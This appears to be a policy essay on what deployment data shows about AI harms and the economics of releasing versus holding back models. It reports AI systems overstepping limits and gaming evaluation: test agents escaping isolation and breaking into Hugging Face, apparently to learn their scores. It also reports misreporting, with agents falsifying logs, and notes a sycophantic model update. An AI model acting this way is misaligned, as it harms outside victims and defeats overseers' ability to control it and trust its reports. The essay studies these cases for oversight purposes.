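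In one of the cases, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and reached some of them through hotel wireless networks. Microsoft's security researchers published their own report on that technique in July 2026. Their report makes Anthropic's account of the break-ins more credible, but it doesn't settle how much of the work Claude did.

In another case, criminals stole the digital key that let a company's software use an AI service, and used it to run attacks for about three weeks. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, which may be why the key remained useful for so long.

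In Mali, Anthropic detected misuse of Claude too late to stop the surveillance system it had helped create. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that a consultant in Bamako used Claude to build the system, which covered about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It let its operators avoid the court order that Malian law requires before networks disclose certain records. Anthropic linked the customer to the state security agency and closed the account, but the finished system relied on models running on local machines and kept working.

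Observers sometimes can't tell from the logs whether anything is wrong. Anthropic described five cases in which people might have been using Claude to help develop biological weapons. All involved working scientists, and the company couldn't establish that any of them meant harm. One had asked for help with a grant application for risky research on a virus.

Governments and companies named in the September report have had little reason to confirm it. The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* presents the cases "as alleged by Anthropic". China's foreign ministry told the newspaper that it wasn't aware of the report and opposed smears against China. The Russian embassy in Washington didn't answer questions about specific allegations.

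Anthropic's claims about distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers, have more support. It accused seven Chinese AI companies of doing this covertly, and three American security agencies had already accused five of them and one other. China called the agencies' charges groundless. The agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them, so their accusations may not be fully independent of Anthropic's. The largest operation, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Even use on that scale can evidently continue for months, whether because a company is slow to spot it or because new accounts replace the banned ones.

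OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and covert influence campaigns. The company notes that the groups behind them usually combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. They may also use different companies' models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). If a group plans a campaign with one company's model and writes its messages with another's, neither company sees the whole campaign.

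### Effects that nobody had tested for

OpenAI learned of one serious fault through ordinary use of ChatGPT rather than a search for misuse. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users began posting examples online over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

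On 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and released the update. It suspected that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had partly caused the problem, since people often approve of answers that agree with them.

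This case only partly supports observing AI in use before restricting it. Wider use exposed the fault, and OpenAI corrected it within days. But a test for sycophancy could have found it earlier, and the company promised to add one. The testers' unease also gave OpenAI a warning before release, but it went ahead because the figures looked good. Some of those figures came from real users, so a government that relied on usage data alone might have approved the update too.

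The problem of users in severe distress took much longer to address. During 2025, journalists reported on people whose delusions had deepened in long conversations with ChatGPT, and in August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. On 27 October the company published estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.15 per cent, possibly including some of the same users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

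ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people and the 0.07 per cent about 560,000. Before publishing the estimates, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and changed how its main model responded. It reported that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common in such conversations.

OpenAI set those standards and measured the improvement itself. The experts who graded answers for it agreed with one another only about three quarters of the time. The company also cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how it measured them could considerably affect the estimates. The estimates don't show whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Someone already in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night, and may be better or worse off afterwards.

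### What a public body would have added

OpenAI could quickly correct the update that made ChatGPT flatter users because it held the logs, anyone who used ChatGPT could see the fault, and the company could move every user back to the old version. With GTG-1002, Anthropic had the evidence on its own servers and could close the accounts. Neither company needed a government's help to act. A government office that collected monthly figures would not have helped OpenAI that weekend and probably wouldn't have noticed GTG-1002.

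After Anthropic reported GTG-1002's activity, a public body could have investigated further. Anthropic believes that the group's behaviour probably reflects how attackers use other companies' models too, but it can observe only the use of its own. An agency with the right to question every developer could have asked the others to search for the same group. It could also have contacted the victims in confidence, compared their records with Anthropic's, and told the public whether the company's account was accurate. Such checks would matter most when a company's account serves its interests. Anthropic, for example, used its report on GTG-1002 to argue that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence.

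Companies also decide which problems to count, and the company that searches hardest for signs of distress or misuse can appear to be the worst. A health agency could have required OpenAI's rivals to publish the same estimates, but it would first have had to define a sign of psychosis, which is harder than defining a business function.

It could also have looked beyond the conversations. With people's consent, researchers could follow a group of heavy users and a similar group of non-users for a year, and compare how often each needed emergency care. OpenAI can't learn this from its logs, because its record of a person ends when they stop using ChatGPT, whatever the reason.

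## What does deployment data miss or show too late?

Some harms never enter a company's records. An official who relies on deployment data can miss a harm because it is very rare, happened before the release, took place on a machine nobody monitors, or looks like the effect of something else.

### Harm too rare for a sample

Suppose the official's staff review a million sessions with the flaw-finding model, chosen at random, and find no harmful ones. They may simply have been lucky. If a share p of all sessions is harmful, the chance that a million random sessions include none is

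(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000 × p)

If 3 in every million sessions were harmful, the chance of seeing none in 1,000,000 sessions would be about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the staff would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at about 3/n after n sessions without an event.

At a rate of three in a million, a model that handles a billion sessions a week could have up to 3,000 harmful ones every week. The true number may be zero, and the official can't tell from her sample. Whether she can accept that uncertainty depends on the harm, since 3,000 cases a week would hardly matter if they were flattering answers but would be disastrous if they were break-ins at hospitals.

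Sampling works well for common problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so a random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 of them. But suppose only ten of the billion weekly sessions are serious attempts to attack a hospital. To have a 95 per cent chance of including even one, staff would have to review about 260 million sessions, which only software can do. If the software checked all the traffic and wrongly flagged one harmless session in 10,000, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a week, alongside at most ten real cases.

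The rule of three also assumes that the staff drew each session independently from all the traffic and that reviewers recognise harm whenever they see it. If the staff instead read everything that 10,000 accounts did, they might still have a million sessions, but from only 10,000 people, and one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. The rule would then allow up to 3 in every 10,000 accounts to be harmful. If reviewers recognise only one harmful session in ten, the upper bound rises tenfold, to 30,000 a week.

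Deliberate attackers undermine both assumptions. GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025, split its campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate. A reviewer reading single sessions might have recognised none of them as part of an attack, and finding no misuse in even a large sample means little if the reviewer can't recognise it. Attacks also come in bursts. A group may do nothing for months and then send thousands of requests in a week, and other groups may copy a pretext that works, so the absence of misuse in one month's sample is weak evidence about the next month.

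For rare and severe harms, officials would learn more from a capability evaluation than from deployment data. Testers can make the dangerous request a thousand times, in different words, instead of waiting for a user to make it.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had tried to isolate the agents running on those models from the internet, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running with reduced safeguards, which companies use in such tests to measure a model's full abilities. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

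The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training runs, they tried to get around the limits on internet access, left notes for one another, and eventually got online | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June–4 July | In a security test, they took control of an internal service that supplied them with software | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
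| 4–7 July | They overloaded the service until it failed | Staff investigated on 5 July, took the service offline, and restarted security tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | They got online by another route and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
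| 19–21 July | They broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack the next day, and it told the public on 21 July |

More than ten weeks passed between the first sign and the public disclosure, and Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

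OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, so the company is the only source for when it noticed each event.

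Anyone who plans to monitor agents through their logs should worry that agents sometimes falsify them. In about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the account of what they did. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but a statistics office that received only monthly totals computed from such records could not detect them.

Anthropic disclosed in July that models it was testing had also breached outside organisations. METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents did things their users hadn't wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The journalist David Sanger (2026) observes that people discovered nearly all of that summer's cases after they had happened.

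A government that starts collecting usage data at release would have recorded nothing about this incident, because the prototype had no customers. The model registry described earlier would have missed it too, since developers would file an entry only before deployment. A release restriction would not have protected Hugging Face either, because the agents did their damage during a capability evaluation, a kind of testing that supporters of approval before release want more of.

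OpenAI says that its safeguards for released models would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, Hugging Face was in more danger from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use than from released models. A government that wants to observe this kind of harm would have to require incident reports from the moment a developer lets a model use tools in training or testing. It should also accept reports from victims, who may notice first.

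### Use that nobody records

After release, a company can track only the use that passes through its own computers. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware leave no central record. Stein and colleagues point out that these users are so scattered that even a government with the power to demand their data would have trouble finding out whom to ask.

This matters more because someone planning a crime has more reason than most people to avoid a service that keeps records, and each wave of account closures adds to that reason. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a company's model every month. The company gets better at catching them, and 600 switch to an open-weight model at home or to a service that promises to keep no logs. Recorded misuse falls by 60 per cent, although just as many people are misusing AI as before. An official who saw only the company's figures would conclude that overall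 misuse had fallen.

The company's effort may still have done some good. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones, so the people who switched are probably using a weaker tool. But the official can't use the logs of the service they left to learn how much weaker the new tool is or what they do with it. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't observe the surveillance system in Mali once it ran on local models.

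Surveys won't help much here, because criminals are unlikely to answer honestly. Investigators can examine what attackers leave behind on a victim's network, whoever hosted the model, but this evidence often won't reveal which model the attackers used or whether they used one at all. The official should therefore treat a fall in recorded misuse as good news only if victims are also reporting fewer attacks.

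### Effects with more than one possible cause

Some changes are large enough to appear in payroll records, but economists disagree about whether AI caused them. The best-studied example is the employment of young people in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over.

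OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Between then and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, taking November 2022 as 100). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

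Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, but weren't dismissing them more often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no job losses across the whole economy. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample.

One of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best clues came from usage data. Anthropic's Economic Index distinguishes conversations in which people hand a task to Claude from those in which they work on it together. The researchers found that young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in that kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for the youngest workers, and the association weakened with age. They found no such association for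 working together with Claude. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but they stress that their findings are descriptive and don't establish a cause.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose a different explanation, remote work. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, so they have a reason to hire experienced people instead. Working from home spread shortly before generative AI did, and in largely the same occupations. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers rank near the top of both and electricians near the bottom.

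Lambert and Schindler tested whether AI or remote work explained a fall in the share of hires going to junior workers, using records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, each seemed to explain it. An increase of two standard deviations in either predicted a drop of around 5 percentage points by 2025. When they put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer beginners. They don't claim to have ruled out strong effects of AI.

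Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with their payroll records, following Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. In their data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged who was junior partly from the position, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age.

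The timing is also in dispute. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming argues that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which points to another cause. He suspects remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and then lost ground. But by November 2022 these occupations were roughly back to where they had been in 2018 and 2019, and young people's employment in them has kept falling behind for more than three years since. Deming's point counts against AI as the original cause of the decline, but AI may still have made it worse.

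The payroll study's own checks give more reason for doubt. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI fell from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the sort of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the comparison hides part of AI's effect.

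The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was only 2 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with about 13 in the ADP records. The ADP sample contains too many large firms, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside it. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. So young people in exposed white-collar jobs have probably fallen behind, but it is unclear how widespread this is or how much of it AI caused.

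More usage data wouldn't settle whether AI reduces hiring of beginners. An AI company's logs can show that accountants ask Claude to reconcile invoices, but they don't record the graduate an accounting firm decided not to hire. Two firms might use AI in the same way, one to avoid hiring beginners and the other to take on more clients and staff. A firm might also turn to AI because it couldn't find beginners, in which case the shortage caused the AI use.

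A statistics office could better separate the effects of AI and remote work by linking records of when each firm adopted AI and for what, how many of its employees work from home, and the ages of the people it hired. If only the AI adopters cut junior hiring among accounting firms whose staff all work in the office, remote work can't be the reason. If remote firms that haven't adopted AI also cut junior hiring, AI can't be the only reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't make these comparisons because ADP anonymises the firms, so the researchers couldn't match them with data on AI adoption.

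Even with linked records, the office would have to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI. A firm that already planned to shrink might buy AI to help it do so, and its later cuts would then seem to be caused by AI. The office could partly correct for this by looking for cases where firms got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their own plans, such as when a software supplier added AI to its product for some customers a year before others.

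Researchers in Denmark have already linked surveys of AI adoption to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that they found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. This finding is reassuring about workers in general, but a small group of beginners could have suffered without changing the average much, and firms had used AI for only a short time.

Another approach is to follow graduates by subject. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rates each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread, then tracks how employment changed for each major. Students who later change their plans because of AI can't distort these ratings. But if the majors that lead to exposed jobs also lead to jobs that people can do from home, the ratings alone won't separate the effects of AI from those of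 remote work.

The dispute matters because the remedies differ. If remote work is mainly to blame, employers could fix much of the problem themselves by training beginners better, whereas Lambert and Schindler think a decline caused by AI would call for more dramatic measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and economists were still arguing about the cause a year later. By then, many people had lost their chance at a first job. Testing ChatGPT before its release wouldn't have identified the cause either, because employers hadn't yet made the hiring decisions in question.

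### Old results and new models

When several companies released models in 2025 that might have helped novices make biological weapons, nobody had run a large public trial of whether such help worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run that summer. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

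Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect, so the result doesn't show that AI didn't help. The margin of error runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at partial progress. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. Even so, the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into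 competent virologists within eight weeks.

The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants often got stuck because the models gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. If a newer model gets those details right, the 2025 result no longer applies. Users may also get better at asking models for help. For this reason, Hong and colleagues limit their conclusion to mid-2025 models and call for further laboratory trials as models and users improve. By the time they published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, companies had released more capable models. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who may need help with different things.

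The same problem affects the million clean sessions. They put an upper bound on harm from one model, with its particular tools and users, and the count starts again when the company replaces the model. To apply an old result to a new model, an official needs some reason to believe that whatever limited the old model still limits the new one. She can often check this without repeating the whole trial. Here, specialists could give the new model the questions that the 2025 models got wrong, which would take days instead of eight weeks. If it still got them wrong, she would have some reason to rely on the old result a little longer. If it got them right, she would need a new trial before telling anyone that the model was safe in a novice's hands.

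## When is it better to release and watch than to hold back?

The official can't know in advance whether the flaw-finding model will do more good than harm. She may find out from its use if she allows the release, or from tests if she holds it back. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first for decisions about whether to build on wild land, and some have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

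### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it is worth in its wild state. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who waits can still build the road later, but can't put a forest back after cutting it down if people turn out to value it highly. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average value choose the irreversible course too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they overlook the chance to learn something and act on it.

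Option value is the extra value a choice has because people can still correct it. The OECD defines one version, quasi-option value, as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It usually makes waiting more attractive, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies an exception when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

This seems to support restricting AI, at least when a company wants to publish a model's weights. But holding a model back can also do irreversible harm. If criminals this year break into hospitals that would have used the model to repair their networks, releasing it next year won't undo the break-ins. A release also keeps the official's options open if the company can still withdraw the model. Option value is therefore a reason to prefer whichever choice leaves her better able to learn and change course.

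It therefore matters whether a decision-maker can learn without going ahead. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives an example of each case. An oil company that wants to know whether there is enough oil off the California coast has to start developing the site by drilling some wells. A botanist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were more like the botanist's. AI involves both kinds of learning. Testers can find out whether a model writes working attacks before it is released, but nobody can find out how it changes hiring until employers use it.

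### A worked example

The two-period set-up in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) lets us put numbers on the choice. Suppose a model yields benefits worth 10 a period but has a 0.1 probability of also doing harm worth 60 in every period. On average it is worth 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 a period, so an official who expected to learn nothing more should release it. Suppose also that one period of use reveals any harm, and that the second period counts as much as the first.

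| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, watch, and withdraw the model if it is harmful | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Hold for one period with a perfect test, then release if safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Release irrevocably | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Hold for one period with a test that reveals nothing, then release | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The 9 is the model's benefit of 10 multiplied by the 90 per cent chance that it is safe. If the model is harmful, it adds nothing because nobody uses it in the second period.

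Henry's point applies when the company plans to publish the weights. An official who forgets that she could learn from a test values waiting at 4 and releasing at 8, so she allows the release. If a perfect test is available, waiting is actually worth 9, and she should hold the model back.

The test adds 5 to the value of waiting, which is the quasi-option value, but waiting is worth only 1 more than an irrevocable release. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes these two quantities, and Fisher and Hanemann show that an earlier critic had confused them. The official needs the second quantity, the difference in value between waiting and releasing. If the harm were 40 a period, a perfect test would still add 3 to the value of waiting, but an irrevocable release would be worth 12 and waiting only 9.

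Real monitoring sometimes fails. Let w be the chance that, if the model is harmful, someone notices and the company withdraws it before the second period. Releasing and watching is then worth

8 + 5w

Releasing and watching beats holding back with a perfect test whenever w is above 20 per cent. Reaching that level is harder than it sounds, because someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the model and get the model out of use. OpenAI did this within days when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. By contrast, economists still disagree about how AI affects the hiring of beginners. For an open-weight model, w is close to zero.

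Under the formula, better monitoring that raises w from 20 to 80 per cent is worth 3, so a government could justify spending up to that much on detecting harm and withdrawing models. It would have to spend the money before it knew whether the model was harmful. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly argue for building government capacity before AI's risks and benefits are unmistakable.

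The size of the harm matters even if withdrawal always works, because withdrawing a model doesn't prevent the harm that revealed the problem. A perfect test and perfect monitoring both make the second period worth 9, so which is better depends on the first period. Once the harm exceeds 100 a period, the model does more harm than good on average in the first period, and the official should hold it back and test it.

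If no useful test exists, the official may have a reason to release a model even when she expects it to do more harm than good at first. With harm of 150 a period, releasing and watching loses 5 on average in the first period and gains 9 in the second, for a total gain of 4, compared with zero for never releasing the model. Never releasing it is better only when the harm exceeds 190. But when the harm is between 100 and 190, she would be exposing the public to an expected net harm in the first period to find out whether the model is safe, and the people exposed might reasonably object to being part of that experiment.

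### What the example omits

Most tests fall between perfect and useless. If a test catches a share t of harmful models and never rejects a safe one, holding for a period is worth 4 + 5t, with harm again at 60. Holding is then better than even an irrevocable release only if the test catches more than 80 per cent of harmful models. False alarms also lower the value of holding. If a test catches every harmful model but rejects a tenth of the safe ones, holding is worth 8.1, barely more than releasing irrevocably.

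The example also compares risks only by their average harm, even when one of them is a catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm of 60,000 has the same average as a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 60, but society may recover from the smaller harm and not from the larger one. After a bad enough release, there may be no second period in which to apply the lesson. For such harms, an official has good reason to give up some average benefit for safety, but the example doesn't show how much.

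The value of holding back a model can depend on what competitors do. If another company will release an equally capable model next month, holding this one back prevents little harm. But if other companies are waiting to see what this one does, releasing it may lead them to shorten their own tests. An official would have to judge which case is more likely before using the figures in the table.

The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The gain of 10 might go to the company and its customers, and the loss of 60 might fall on patients in a hospital that never bought the product. A total of 13 doesn't make the release fair to those patients unless someone protects or compensates them.

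### Why the economic models disagree

Economists who model these decisions have reached very different conclusions about how fast AI should spread, mainly because some assume people can learn about its harms without using it, while others assume they can learn only by using it. The conclusions also depend on how easily people can stop using it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the case for going slowly. They imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year that passes without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should adopt the technology once

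gain from using it this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lifetime loss from being stuck

In their illustration, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60.

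When the potential damage is large compared with a technology's output, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future losses by 4 per cent a year, so a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent is equivalent to losing about $71 today, while one that grows by 3.8 per cent is equivalent to losing $500. The faster-growing technology also brings more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay forgoes relatively little of them. When the damage is small compared with output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

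The exact number of years deserves little weight. The $500 is so large because 3.8 per cent is very close to the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain all these values are, and they chose the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. The speed of learning matters just as much. In their illustration, 20 years without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming from 20 per cent to only about 8 per cent. If a coming disaster arrived after two years on average instead of 20, full adoption would come after about 12 years under the same formula in the slower-growing case.

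Their case for delay also depends on some sectors being unable to switch back to the old technology. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side of the formula would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. This is more optimistic than the worked example because they assume that everyone recognises the disaster when it strikes and that those who can switch do so at once. Their argument is therefore stronger for restricting open-weight models than for restricting a model that its developer can withdraw, provided someone would notice the harm promptly.

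Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left alone adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow every sector but wouldn't change which sectors adopt first. If the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, a government may do better to forbid the technology in those sectors until people know more about it, and let other sectors decide for themselves whether to use it. An official could apply the same idea to the flaw-finding model by letting companies scan their own software but temporarily forbidding its use on hospital equipment.

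Gans objects to the assumption that learning doesn't depend on use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, gives examples of harms that he thinks people can hardly assess in a laboratory, including misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. If people can discover these harms only by using AI, slower adoption also delays their discovery. Gans compares how fast a government should let AI spread in the first period if it can learn about harms with how fast it should if it can't. In his terms, an optimist expects AI's benefits to exceed its harms on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

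| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Faster | Optimists slower, pessimists faster |
| Only through tests | No change | Optimists slower, pessimists no change |

The pessimist's case resembles the example where the harm is 150, in which releasing and watching was better than never releasing. Even when people can't stop using AI, a pessimist may want to try it on a limited scale.

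This supports staged release, in which a company widens access in steps, with a review between them. Suppose harm is 80 a period, nobody can take the model away from people who already have it, and the chance of discovering harm equals the share of users who get the model first. In Gans's set-up, releasing the model to everyone at once is then worth 4, while starting with about 64 per cent of users is worth 4.9, because the official can protect the rest if harm appears. Staged release wouldn't work for published weights, which the first group could copy for everyone else. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* also favours small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage.

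Gans finds that protecting people from harm can reduce the value of learning about it. If hospitals strengthened their networks so that the harm fell from 60 to 20 a period, perfect monitoring would add only 1 to the value of an otherwise irrevocable release, instead of 5. A government that can afford strong defences may therefore need less monitoring.

Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period. The dispute over young workers shows that this is too optimistic for some of the harms he has in mind. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits better where a test can reveal a danger, such as a model's ability to write attacks. They accept that early use might also help people learn, and suggest that this could justify trying a technology in a few sectors. An official can therefore apply both arguments to the same model, holding it back until she has tested it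 for dangerous abilities and then releasing it to learn how it affects hospitals and jobs.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018, revised 2021) models learning both before and after release. Testing before release costs money but exposes nobody to the product, while use after release produces evidence along with benefits or harm. An ideal planner would keep testing until the product seemed good enough to approve or bad enough to abandon, and would withdraw an approved product if enough bad news arrived.

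The planner would demand more confidence to approve a product than to leave it on the market. With the worked example's original payoffs, a model breaks even when the probability that it is safe is about 83 per cent. Once the model was in use, she would let the probability fall somewhat below that before withdrawing it for good, because she would still be learning and later evidence might be more favourable. Before release, she can keep learning without putting anyone at risk, so she has a reason to wait for better evidence.

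A company has different incentives because, in this economic model, it earns the same whether or not its product is harmful. Without regulation, it would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it. A government can respond by making the company pay for harm, ordering withdrawals or requiring approval. Henry and colleagues find that the best combination of these measures depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company.

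If the company collects the whole benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough, because it then faces the same gains and losses as society. If others receive a small part of the benefit, the government should approve and withdraw products as an ideal planner would, and use some liability to stop the company from spending too long testing unpromising products. If others receive a large part, the company has too little reason to test. The government should then drop liability, approve products on weaker evidence and be slower to withdraw them, to make the research worthwhile for the company.

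That last result gives some support to releasing early and watching, but only with the approval requirement still in place. It also assumes that the company needs encouragement to do research, which a government could provide with a subsidy instead of a lenient standard. Henry and colleagues think American aircraft regulation fits their theory, since the regulator lets manufacturers certify many components themselves. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from its first flight to certification, and the US government grounded it after two crashes. The case is consistent with their account of how regulators behave, but it doesn't show that the regulator was wise to approve the plane on those terms.

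Three of their assumptions are doubtful for AI. They assume that test results and evidence from use become public, but AI companies control much of both. They assume that the government can order a product off the market, but that doesn't work once a model's weights are published. They also assume that the company can pay for the harm it causes. Liability restrains a company least when the potential harm is greatest, because a company that would go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to care whether the damage is ten times its assets or a thousand times.

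An official may not know which of these accounts of learning applies to a new model. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) finds that a regulator in this position who wants the best guarantee against the worst case can combine a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on how much a company may experiment. For an AI model, the limit might be a cap on the number of users in the first stage of a release. The limit contains the damage if learning goes badly, and the fixed tax leaves the company free to respond to what it learns.

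### The precautionary principle

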